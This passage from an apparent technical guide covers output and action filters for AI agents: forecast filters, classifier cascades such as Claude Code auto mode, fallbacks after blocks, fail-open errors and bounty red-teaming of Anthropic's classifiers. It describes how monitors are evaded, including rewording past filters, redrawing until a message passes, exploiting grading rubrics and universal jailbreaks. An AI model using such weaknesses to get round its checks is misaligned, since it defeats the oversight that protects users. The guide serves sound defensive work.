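| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.51 / 89.81 | 75.12 / 83.31 | 78.29 / 85.15 |

Binding forecasts made all four agents safer on these tasks, though GLM and GPT-5.6 Terra completed noticeably less. Optional forecasts had little effect and made two agents slightly less safe. The agents requested a forecast in only 25% to 47% of the tasks. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but the recorded rate of unsafe actions becoming safe never exceeded 20%.

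Binding forecasts mostly failed on the other tasks, which were simulated household chores. The share of chores that the agent completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three models. GLM had the largest drop, from 28% to 21%.

Binding forecasts also increased token use by a factor of 6.31 on the digital tasks, from about 135,000 to 850,000 tokens per task, and by a factor of 3.15 on the chores. Each check repeats much of the agent's history, and revised actions have to be checked again.

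### How far ahead the forecasts reach

To measure the forecasts separately from the agents, Zhao and colleagues stopped recorded runs at various points and asked models whether a particular later action would be risky. They asked about up to six actions on the digital tasks, including the one the agent was about to take, and up to three on the chores. They then compared the answers with what happened in the recordings.

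For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first action, while accuracy, the share of all answers that were right, stayed fairly high. Accuracy can stay high when recall is low because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a model that never gives a warning is 95% accurate and has a recall of zero. Recall did not drop in every case, and for some models it recovered at later steps. Models often did better when they had the full rules for the task.

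Forecasting several steps ahead requires predicting the agent's later decisions as well as their consequences. If a model predicts each step correctly 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets six steps in a row right only 53% of the time. SafePred summarises the future in one judgement, which avoids writing out the intermediate steps but still depends on guessing where they lead.

### Safe results from wrong forecasts

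Zhao and colleagues then tampered with the binding forecasts for the agent based on Qwen3.5-27B. Replacing the explanation with irrelevant text raised the safety score from 85.10 to 88.56 but lowered task completion from 82.41 to 71.92. They conclude that agents don't faithfully use what the forecasts contain.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. In four of the five kinds of tampering, including this one, the team changed the explanation but kept the verdict on whether the action was risky, so the filter could still block the same kinds of action. The result suggests that blocking provided most of this agent's safety, and that the explanation mainly helped it find another way to finish the task. The Gemini agent did need the explanation. It became less safe and completed fewer tasks when the text was irrelevant, damaged or missing.

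In the remaining test, the team reversed the filter's verdicts, so that it blocked actions it judged safe and allowed those it judged risky. The safety score rose to 90.13, and task completion fell to 13.67. For Gemini's agent, the figures were 100.00 and 4.70. Most of an agent's actions are harmless, so the reversed filter presumably blocked nearly everything, leaving the agent few chances to break rules. Judged on safety alone, the reversed filter would beat the working one. Comparing a forecast-based filter with one that blocks the same share of messages at random would show whether the forecast adds anything.

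Accurate forecasts did not solve the problem either. Instead of predicting the effect of each proposed action, the team ran the action in a separate copy of the digital environment and checked the result. Qwen's agent scored 84.71 for safety, about the same as with ordinary forecasts. Testing one action cannot show what the agent will do afterwards, and it detects only the kinds of harm that the checks cover.

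A filter can correctly block a dangerous action and then allow it on a second attempt, as happened in one recorded chore. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The filter blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the simulated strip had no switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the forecaster still identified the danger but rated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, partly because the task required pouring. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check. A filter could guard against this by storing its reason for blocking an action and requiring evidence that the reason no longer applies.

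### From actions to messages

The tests of SafePred, DreamGuard and Zhao and colleagues' agents all measured actions, although in some of the digital tasks agents sent messages through tools, for example by publishing a report. In one case, the agent requested a forecast before filing a compliance report. The forecaster found no personal data in the text and put the risk at zero. The agent filed the report, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule. A forecaster that checks only the outgoing text can miss a violation in how the agent obtained the information.

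The methods for forecasting the effects of actions should carry over fairly directly to messages that work like commands. A purchase order, for example, has a definite effect on the client's budget, which a program can calculate before the agent sends the order. The effects of persuasion and disclosure are harder to forecast because they depend on how someone reacts. A builder can test a command in a copy of a computer system, but can't test a message to a supplier that way. A language model can stand in for the supplier, as in the simulated negotiations of Lewis and colleagues, but their agent learned to exploit a simulated partner that conceded more easily than people did.

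The acceptable delay also depends on the task. A forecast that takes several seconds hardly matters for an e-mail, but it would in a live chat or a long run of tool calls. An agent that sends ten e-mails a day has time for a long forecast before each one.

A sensible forecast for the buying agent would cover the supplier's next reply and likely price. The forecaster probably cannot predict damage to the relationship over the following year, so the builder could guard against it with fixed rules, such as a ban on false claims about rival quotes.

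The builder can check the short forecast against the client's old correspondence by hiding each supplier's reply, asking the model to predict it from the earlier e-mails, and comparing the two, much as Zhao and colleagues did with recorded runs. This measures how well the model predicts replies to messages that people chose to send. It gives less information about the messages a filter should stop, because few of those are in the archive and nobody knows how the supplier would have answered the rest.

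## Combining filters and handling blocked messages

A builder who combines a quick word-pattern check with a slow forecast of the supplier's reply has to decide which runs first and what the agent does when either blocks a message.

### The order of checks

Suppose a message must pass two checks, where check 1 costs *c*₁ and blocks a share *q*₁ of messages, and check 2 costs *c*₂ and blocks a share *q*₂. If check 1 runs first, check 2 never receives the messages that check 1 blocked, so the average cost per message is

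*c*₁ + (1 − *q*₁)*c*₂.

If the two checks flag messages independently, check 1 should run first when *q*₁/*c*₁ is greater than *q*₂/*c*₂. For example, a word list might cost $0.01 per thousand messages and block 5%, while a classifier costs $2 and blocks 30%. Running the word list first costs $1.91 per thousand messages and running the classifier first costs $2.01, so the word list should go first even though it blocks fewer messages.

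When each check can only block messages, the order of the checks affects how much computation they take but not which messages get through. If an early check can approve a message outright, the order also affects which messages get through, because the later checks don't run on approved messages. An early check must therefore approve a message only when it is almost certainly acceptable.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a sequence for Claude Code, an agent that writes software. Tools on a fixed list, such as those that read files, run without further checks because they can't change anything. Edits inside the project folder are also allowed, since the user can review and undo them. Almost everything else, including commands and messages to outside services, goes to a classifier.

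Users can add their own rules to approve commands automatically. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, nearly half of command-line users had added such rules for shell commands. Many of these rules approved any program written in a language such as Python, and such a program can do almost anything. Auto mode suspends rules this broad because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

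The classifier has two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. The second reviews only what the first flagged, and reasons before giving a verdict. On 10,000 real tool calls, the second stage cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. The second stage therefore cleared about 95% of the false alarms, but released about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

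In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for instance, doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

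### When a second filter helps

If a system blocks everything that either of two filters flags, and their mistakes are unrelated, then

recall = 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂), and false positive rate = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂).

If two filters make errors independently, and each has 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate, flagging every message that either one flags gives 96% recall and a 19% false positive rate. If both filters flag exactly the same messages, the second one adds nothing. The improvement in recall depends on how many of the bad messages missed by the first filter are caught by the second, whose recall on those messages can be much lower than its overall recall.

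Anthropic measured how much a person's mistakes overlap with a classifier's. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, it replaced one request for permission with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, and the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. Of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, the testers refused only 6. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

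Filters that examine different things are more likely to make different mistakes. Kachuee and colleagues tested this with MAS-Guard, their system for teams of agents. It combines model-based checks inside each agent, a topic policy for messages, and fixed rules about routes, formats and capabilities. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against agents based on GPT-5.6 Terra.

| Checks in use | ACIArena (attacks that spread between agents) | AgentLeak (leaks of private data) | OverThink (decoys that waste computation) | All six test sets |
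|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 23.1 | 34.5 | 27.1 |
| Fixed rules | 22.3 | 22.8 | 33.4 | 26.4 |
| Checks inside agents | 23.8 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 7.8 |
| Topic policy | 12.0 | 5.7 | 34.6 | 21.7 |
| Checks inside agents and topic policy | 12.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| All three | 11.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 4.8 |

The checks inside agents stopped every OverThink attack but almost none in ACIArena, where the topic policy halved the number of successful attacks. Both helped on AgentLeak, but some of the attacks they stopped were the same. If the two had missed attacks independently, about 2.5% of AgentLeak attacks would have succeeded instead of 4.4%, although the margin of error is nearly as large as this difference. The fixed rules added little in these tests, but they need the fewest resources of the three to run.

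MAS-Guard applies the strictest verdict when its checks disagree. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on models that check mathematical answers, provides some evidence for this choice. It reports that these models tend to accept too many answers, and that the answers they disagreed on were mostly wrong. Filters that block too much need a different rule, because applying the strictest verdict also blocks every message that any one filter wrongly flags, as happened in Cicero's ensemble.

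### Reviewing only doubtful replies

An input filter gives most requests a clearly high or low score, so a builder can save work by reviewing the agent's reply only when the request's score is in the middle. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested this using Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text, as the filter for a small Qwen model. They used 720 requests labelled harmful and 250 harmless requests, many of which sound dangerous.

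In the version with review, the system blocked requests that scored 0.9 or more and answered those below 0.3 without further checks. For the rest, Qwen wrote a reply, and Jev then judged it.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Requests needing review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Input filter, threshold 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Input filter with review | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
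| Input filter, threshold 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Input filter with review, retuned | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

Raising only the input filter's threshold cut wrong refusals from 10.8% to 4.0%, the same reduction seen with review, and led to fewer answers to harmful requests. Of the 79 replies that Jev reviewed, it blocked 7 to harmful requests and 6 to harmless ones. Retuning all the thresholds together gave review a small advantage, which disappeared when Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose the thresholds on 60% of the requests and tested them on the rest.

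Review may have helped so little because the same model made both judgements and was given the reply without the question. The study also counted any answer to a harmful request as a failure, even if the answer was safe. One of the researchers read 40 such answers from the unfiltered model and found that 6 were safe. A reviewer should release safe answers, so the count may understate the benefit of review. A builder considering this design should still compare it with a retuned input filter, which is cheaper and simpler.

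### What to do after a block

Suppose the buying agent's filter blocks this e-mail: "Please quote for 500 bearings. Our client's line stops on 14 March." The builder could choose any of these fallbacks:

| Fallback | What the supplier receives | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Draw another candidate | A newly written request for a quote | A later candidate gives away the deadline in words the filter misses |
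| Trim the message | "Please quote for 500 bearings." | The remaining text may be misleading or still contain a hint |
| Refuse | "I can't discuss our client's schedule." | The refusal suggests that the schedule matters |
| Stay silent | Nothing | The parts never arrive |
| Hand over to a weaker model | A plainer e-mail | The other model may know the deadline too |
| Ask a person | Whatever the person approves | Delay, or approval without careful reading |

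Trimming keeps the acceptable part of a message and takes little computation, but it works only if the bad part is easy to separate. The filter also has to check the shortened text, since removing a sentence can change the meaning of the next one. A more flexible method is to erase the end of an unfinished text and let the model continue from there. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a mathematical basis for occasionally doing this when the checker that judges the unfinished text makes mistakes. Erasing only the end keeps more of the text than starting again, but a service can't erase words that the user has already read.

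With a refusal, the recipient knows that something went wrong, so refusals suit users who can rephrase the request or go elsewhere. Sending nothing works when nobody needs the message. Cicero could skip a message and still make its move in Diplomacy, but if a filter silently blocks an agent's order to a supplier, the supplier won't send the parts.

A weaker model is a good fallback when the danger comes from the model's ability, as with the biology questions that Fable 5 passes to Opus. The buying agent, however, has to keep the deadline secret, and a weaker model that knows the deadline might reveal it more clumsily. A better fallback would be a model of any strength that has never received the deadline.

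Asking a person makes sense for rare and serious decisions. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, most of which are probably safe. In the study with paid testers, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Users pay more attention to larger decisions, and they reject 39% of the plans Claude asks them to approve. A person might therefore review the buying agent's negotiating plan and the few e-mails it can't get past the filter, but not every e-mail.

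### Drawing again until a message passes

Drawing another candidate is the easiest fallback to automate, and Cicero usually did this. When Bakhtin and colleagues tuned the nonsense filter, 24% of the candidates were nonsense. The filter caught 90.2% of these but also blocked about 55% of the other candidates, so Cicero needed an average of 2.72 candidates for each message it sent.

Other filters raise the number of candidates Cicero needs per message. If the nonsense filter, the intent test and the fixed rules worked independently, at the rates the team measured in real games, about 32% of candidates would pass all three. Cicero would then need about 3.1 candidates per message.

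The messages that pass still include some nonsense. If *b* is the share of candidates that are bad, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

share of sent messages that are bad = *b*(1 − *r*) / [*b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)].

With Cicero's figures this is about 6.4%. Now suppose that the game reaches a confusing position in which 90% of the candidates are nonsense, and that the filter is as accurate as before. Out of 1,000 candidates:

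| | Ordinary position | Confusing position |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense that passes | 24 | 88 |
| Sensible messages that pass | 345 | 45 |
| Share of sent messages that are nonsense | 6.4% | 66% |
| Candidates needed per message | 2.72 | 7.5 |

If Cicero keeps drawing candidates until one passes the filter, it sends nonsense about 66% of the time in the confusing position. If it drew only one candidate, it would send nonsense only 9% of the time, because the filter would usually leave it with nothing to send. Redrawing gives the model more chances to produce nonsense that the filter misses, without making the filter any better at judging each candidate.

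The calculation assumes that *b*, *r* and *f* stay constant from one candidate to the next and that recall is the same in both positions. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. If the dialogue model has misread the board, it may repeat the same mistake in every candidate, and the filter may miss it every time. Recall could also be lower in confusing positions.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar problem with programs. They had language models write up to 200 solutions to each programming task and accepted the first that passed a limited set of tests. They then ran more thorough tests to find accepted solutions that were wrong. Tasks that needed more attempts tended to be harder, and the solutions accepted for them were more often wrong. Weaker models also produced more of these false passes. When accepting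 a wrong solution carried a penalty, the best limit on attempts was often below 10, even with free computation. For some weak models it was zero, meaning that using the model did more harm than good.

The same reasoning gives a limit on how many candidate messages Cicero should try. Suppose 5% of positions are confusing in the way described, and the rest are ordinary. Each block makes it more likely that the current position is a confusing one, so the value of another attempt falls. If a sensible message scores 1 point and nonsense scores −8, the best limit is five candidates; if nonsense scores −4, the best limit is nine. With a limit of five, Cicero would send nonsense in 34% of the confusing positions instead of 66%, and would stop without sending a message in about 10% of the ordinary ones.

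Repeated blocks are therefore evidence of a confusing position as well as of bad messages. In this example, five blocks in a row raise the chance that the position is confusing from 5% to about 20%, and ten raise it to about 55%. A builder should limit the number of attempts, record when the agent reaches the limit, and then use a different fallback.

Claude Code works this way, except that the agent also learns why the classifier blocked an action and is told to find a safer way to do the task rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user, or ends the run if no user is present. Anthropic says this makes false positives tolerable. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a run of 1,000 tool calls would have about four, so a filter that ended the run at the first block would stop nearly every run of that length.

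Telling the agent why its message was blocked makes the next attempt more likely to be acceptable, but it also reveals what the filter looks for. If the buying agent is told only that it can't write "14 March", it might write "the middle of the month" instead. The feedback should therefore describe the policy, such as "do not reveal when the client needs the parts", and the filter should check the new message in full.

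### Filters between agents

In a team of agents, one agent's output can become another's instructions, so a check at the end may come too late. In Claude Code, one agent can delegate work to another, and a classifier checks both the assignment and the result. The first check is necessary because the second agent treats the assignment as a request from the user. If the first agent has gone beyond what the user asked for, the second agent can't tell from its conversation, but the classifier can refuse the assignment at the first check.

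The second agent may also read a web page with planted instructions while it works. When the agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did. If the classifier finds a problem, it still delivers the result but adds a warning, which the first agent has to take seriously.

Kachuee and colleagues instead give each agent a written charter that sets out its role, the topics it may discuss and the kinds of message it may send or receive. A check can allow a message, send it back for reflection, ask the user to confirm it, or block it. In one test, an agent assigned to prepare a quiz for one student requested all the students' records. The agent's internal checks allowed the request, and its route and format were valid, but the charter's topic policy blocked it because it went beyond the assigned task.

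Some teams include an agent from another company that exposes only its incoming and outgoing messages. MAS-Guard can check those messages but not what the agent does in between. If the agent has already e-mailed the client's deadline to someone else, blocking its final report won't undo the disclosure. The builder can best protect the deadline by withholding it from any agent that doesn't need it.

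### When the filter itself fails

A filter can crash, time out or lose its connection. A system "fails open" if it then sends messages unchecked and "fails closed" if it holds them back. Microsoft documents a filter for its Azure models that fails open. If the filter is down or takes too long, the request still succeeds and returns the model's text. The only sign is an error object in the response, with the message "The contents are not filtered". An application that doesn't look for this object will treat the text as approved. Microsoft's *Content filtering* lists checking for the error object as a best practice.

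Suppose a company sends a million messages a month, 1% of them bad, and its filter has 90% recall but is unavailable 0.1% of the time. Failing open would let through about 10 bad messages a month, compared with about 1,000 that the filter would miss while working. This estimate assumes that failures are random. If long messages are more likely both to time out and to contain something harmful, failing open would let through more than 10.

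Failing closed can stop the whole service, so the choice depends on how much harm a delay would do. The buying agent can hold its e-mails in a queue until the filter recovers, which usually does little harm. A live chat can't be delayed as long, and might switch to fixed rules and a narrower range of subjects in the meantime.

A filter can also identify a violation correctly but too late, after the text has been released. Microsoft has offered an asynchronous mode that shows the model's text immediately and checks it afterwards, with a warning guaranteed within about 1,000 characters of the violation. In the red-team trial run by Sharma and colleagues, the software error that let through up to 128 extra tokens initially seemed to offer a way to bypass the classifier on almost any question. Those tokens leave room for about a hundred words, and the buying agent could reveal its client's deadline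 in ten words.

The application's handling of blocked messages needs testing too. When Azure's filter blocks a reply, the application normally receives no text, but it occasionally receives part of a long reply. The application has to check why the reply ended. Otherwise, the buying agent might send the supplier a blank e-mail or half a sentence.

### Channels that no filter checks

A filter has no effect on a message that never reaches it. Toyoda and colleagues measured how often this happens by running agents through 15 fixed actions and comparing each control's log with the record from a sensor in the operating system's kernel. The actions covered only four of the 15 paths in their wider analysis, but they included ordinary tool calls, direct network connections and file changes.

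One arrangement combined the agent's own permission system with a gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. Together they checked all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. The gateway gave the builder more information about some of the tool calls, but it covered no additional actions, because both controls depended on the agent using its tools in the normal way.

A control in the kernel did no better in practice. Toyoda and colleagues concluded that a control there could check 13 of the 15 paths, but ActPlane, the product they tested, checked seven of the 15 actions. It missed all seven tool calls because it had no hooks (points where it intercepts events) for them.

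Closing a channel can be more reliable than checking it. Toyoda and colleagues added a network block to the gateway and confirmed with the kernel sensor that the block had stopped both direct connections. The buying agent's builder could similarly let the agent reach suppliers only through one e-mail tool, put the filter inside that tool and block all other outgoing connections. The agent could still write a program that tries to contact a supplier directly, but the connection would fail.

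A filter may also be in the right place but not yet working. Before each run, Toyoda and colleagues' software attempts an action that the policy must deny. The run starts only if the control blocks the action and logs it. The buying agent could do the same every morning by trying to send a made-up deadline to an internal address. If the e-mail arrives, the agent should send nothing else until someone repairs the filter.

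## Testing whether a filter works

The buying agent's daily test with a made-up deadline shows that its filter is running, but not how often it is right. Testing the filter on a set of labelled messages estimates its recall and false positive rate. A trial on ordinary traffic shows how many messages it would block, and red teaming shows how hard it is to get something past it on purpose. A filter that does well on one of these tests can do badly on the others.

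### Labelled messages

The builder first collects messages and has people judge each one against the written policy. As in the test with paired replies, each harmful message should have a harmless counterpart with similar wording. For the buying agent, the builder could pair "the line stops in two weeks" with "our office closes in two weeks".

The labellers need to know the setting. A purchasing manager can judge whether "we would like to settle this soon" would lead a supplier to raise the price, but most other people would have to guess. At least two people should label each message separately, because their disagreements show where the policy is unclear. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five filters on hate-speech examples in eleven languages. In French, individual native speakers had labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless examples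 as hateful, so a filter's false positive rate on those examples depends largely on whose labels the test uses.

The builder should choose the threshold and any other settings on one set of labelled messages and measure the result on another, since filters such as Cicero's do worse on new messages than on those used for tuning. When Cunningham and colleagues combined a probe with a separate classifier, they chose the weights that stopped the most attacks on the test set, which makes the combination look better than it is. Equal weights did almost as well, so the exaggeration was probably small.

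Related messages also belong in the same set. If half of a negotiation is in the training data and half in the test, the filter may recognise the supplier or the product instead of the disclosure. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem with their recorded attacks by testing only on attempts from people with no attempts in the training data.

### How little a small set proves

In *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, Sidik and Rokach (2026) describe a system that limits which tools an agent can use. It has an optional output filter, based on Llama Guard 3, that reads the agent's written replies. In their test, the filter flagged all four dangerous replies and none of the three harmless ones, which they report as 100% detection and no false positives.

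If the true recall is *r*, the chance of catching all *n* dangerous replies is *rⁿ*. A filter with a recall of only 40% would still catch all four dangerous replies about 2.6% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for recall excludes only values that would give that result less than 2.5% of the time, so it runs from about 40% to 100%. By the same reasoning, the false positive rate could be as high as 71%.

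| Harmful messages tested, all caught | Lowest recall in the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 4 | 40% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 72 | 95% |
| 368 | 99% |

The filter produced a false positive when Sidik and Rokach tried it with another agent. It classified the markup around an ordinary tool call as a violent crime, so they changed the system to skip replies that contain only tool calls. None of the three harmless test replies had included such markup.

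Their method of collecting the replies is still worth copying. The agent's model sometimes gave a dangerous answer to a request and sometimes refused it, so rerunning the requests would have tested the model and the filter together. They saved the dangerous answers and ran the filter on that fixed set, which allows a fair comparison between two versions of a filter.

### Public benchmarks and new data

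Public benchmarks provide thousands of free labelled examples, but a guard model's developers may have trained it on them or on very similar text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Every model was less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best on the public prompts, dropped from 91.0% to 33.8%. The smallest drop was 6.5 points, for a Granite Guardian model that scored only 56.2% on the public prompts.

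Some of these drops are misleading because the two sets had different proportions of harmful prompts. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guard that rarely flags anything would lose accuracy on the new set even if its recall stayed the same. This seems to have happened with the larger Llama Guard 3, which lost 26 points of accuracy even though Young's other figures imply a recall of roughly 20% on both sets. Qwen3Guard did catch a smaller share of the harmful prompts in the new set. By the same calculation, its recall fell from about 91% to about 30%.

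The reason for that decline is less certain. Qwen3Guard may have learned the public prompts, or the new ones may simply be harder. Young wrote them to sound like plausible professional requests. In one, someone claiming to work for a supplier asks how to get into a company's vendor database. A guard whose policy doesn't cover fraud could reasonably let that through.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop for a detector called protectai-v2, whose F1 fell from a perfect 1.0 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data to 0 on 200 unseen examples. The unseen examples may also have tested a somewhat different skill, but a buyer could not have judged that skill from the benchmark score.

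Young found two further problems that a builder can easily check for. Two of the guards answered the harmful prompt instead of judging it in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses, so a test should confirm that the guard's output is a verdict. The accuracy of ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the template around the prompt, so the builder should test the exact template that the product will use. Young tested the guards only on prompts, all in English, so his figures don't show how well they judge an agent's replies.

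### When harm is rare

Labelled sets usually contain a far higher proportion of harmful messages than real traffic does. Suppose an agent sends a million messages, of which 100 are harmful, and the filter has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.05%. It catches 90 harmful messages and wrongly blocks about 500 of the other 999,900. Its precision is 90 / 590, or about 15%.

Perfect recall would raise precision only to 17%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 26%. When harm is this rare, most of the messages the filter blocks are harmless, so precision depends more on the false positive rate than on recall.

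Whether 15% precision is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged messages. For the buying agent, 15% is well above the break-even point of about 5%. If a leaked deadline costs $8,000 and a needless delay costs $400, blocking the flagged messages would save $720,000 and waste $200,000. The filter could instead send all 590 to a person, who would need about 50 hours to review them at five minutes each. But if a company closed users' accounts because of a flag, without further checks, about 85 of every 100 people it punished would be innocent.

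### Ordinary traffic

A false positive rate of 0.05% is too low to measure on a few hundred harmless examples, so the builder needs real traffic. Sharma and colleagues ran their later classifiers on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The difference was not statistically significant, but the classifiers may still have caused extra refusals. If they caused all 19, the true increase was probably between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

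Sharma and colleagues also collected 1,000 real conversations about chemistry. The model itself refused 3.6% of these, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the share they added in general traffic.

A builder can test a filter on live traffic by running it in shadow mode, where it scores messages but blocks nothing. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system this way from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of the traffic. That figure includes correct catches, but most of the flags were probably false alarms because harmful requests are rare.

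Comparing 0.05% with 0.38% exaggerates the new design's improvement. Anthropic's later version of the older design, which had separate classifiers for inputs and replies, refused 0.073% of production traffic in its first week. The exchange classifier refused 0.038% and the first cascade 0.036%, both less than the final system. Most of the drop from 0.38% therefore happened before Anthropic introduced the exchange classifier and the probe, perhaps because of different thresholds, training data or traffic.

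Shadow mode can't show how people respond to being blocked. Some will rephrase a harmless question until it passes, some will leave, and attackers will start looking for a way around the filter.

### A bounty for breaking the filter

Ordinary users rarely try to defeat a filter, so Anthropic paid people to try. For the first test of its Constitutional Classifiers, it invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively took part. They were given ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and asked to find a universal bypass, a single method that gets detailed answers to all ten. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for each report, depending on how many questions the reported method got answered, and paid out $95,000 in total.

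Anthropic looked for universal bypasses because making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training can't tell which answers are wrong. In a simple model by Sharma and colleagues, a person has a 95% chance of completing a step with a full answer and a 50% chance with half the detail. The chance of completing ten steps is about 60% if every answer is full, and about 7% if each answer has a 40% chance of containing only half the detail. Real steps aren't independent, and people can ask follow-up questions, so the model only illustrates why partial answers are less dangerous.

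To grade an answer, the team had a model without safeguards answer the same question several times. A language model turned the key facts in those answers into a rubric of points to look for. Another model then counted how many of these points the participant's answer contained. The answer counted as a success if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at this level. Nine answered more than six. Under a stricter standard that required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, based on usage logs and participants' self-reported hours.

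This version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result shows that a very strict filter can resist skilled attackers but leaves open whether a usable one can.

The grading also had weaknesses, and many of the best reports exploited the rubric rather than the filter. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that scored points because of their length. Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers would have been much less useful than answers from the unguarded model.

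A builder who uses a model as a grader should compare a sample of its grades with human grades. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this with 300 answers. Their grader, GPT-5.2, agreed with two human evaluators on 93% to 97% of them.

The team also reused attacks from the bounty to compare defences, testing a random tenth of the participants' queries. With only its usual safety training, Claude gave harmful answers to about 14% of them. An input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%, so the output classifier stopped about three quarters of what the input classifier missed. These rates are low partly because participants had often changed the meaning of the questions.

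### Automated attacks and a public test

Sharma and colleagues tested the later, less strict classifiers with attacks that a program had assembled from known techniques. They held back 5,681 attempts that used techniques missing from the training data. The system refused over 95% of these attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them.

Such a test is quick to repeat after every change, but its attacks don't adapt to the filter as human attackers do. In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get a version of Claude guarded by these classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal bypass.

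Sharma and colleagues point out that the participants had two advantages over a real attacker. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the test, but in normal use it could fix a weakness as soon as it found one. The grader mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question.

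### Failures per thousand queries

By 2026, Anthropic had put different amounts of effort into testing four systems, so a count of successful attacks would have favoured the systems that people attacked least. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divided the number of high-risk failures by the number of queries. A high-risk failure is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The last column gives a 95% interval for each rate, calculated from the counts assuming that failures are independent.

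| System | Queries | High-risk failures | Failures per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| First cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The rates fall from top to bottom, but the intervals overlap heavily. If the exchange classifier were no better than the separate classifiers, it would still have two or fewer of the two systems' 15 combined failures about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 failures in 993,000 queries. This is better evidence that they improve on the older design than any single row, but it isn't enough to rank them.

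Anthropic also changed the tests for the cascade and the final system. It raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with their rubrics. It paid 5% more for each answer with at least three quarters of the unguarded detail, because earlier participants had little reason to continue once they reached half. These changes probably made participants more effective, so the newer systems may be somewhat better than their rates suggest.

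In an estimated 1,736 hours, no participant found an attack on the final system that answered all eight questions at half the detail. In the bounty programme, no single attack on the cascade answered all eight with about as much detail as an unguarded model. However, expert red teamers outside the programme found universal bypasses of the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty without a winner therefore shows roughly how much effort these participants spent without success. A more skilled or better-equipped group may need less effort to find a bypass.

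Few companies can pay for thousands of hours of attacks, and the buying agent doesn't need them. Its builder could ask five colleagues to spend an afternoon trying to get the agent to reveal a made-up deadline, offer a small prize for succeeding, and add every successful attack to the labelled set.

### Unequal errors across languages and dialects

A filter with good average results may work badly for some of the people it affects. Sabadin and colleagues measured both kinds of error in each language, using hateful statements without slurs or insults and harmless statements that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. These are their results for two current guard models:

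| Language | Qwen3Guard-8B: hate missed | Qwen3Guard-8B: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.7% | 60.7% |
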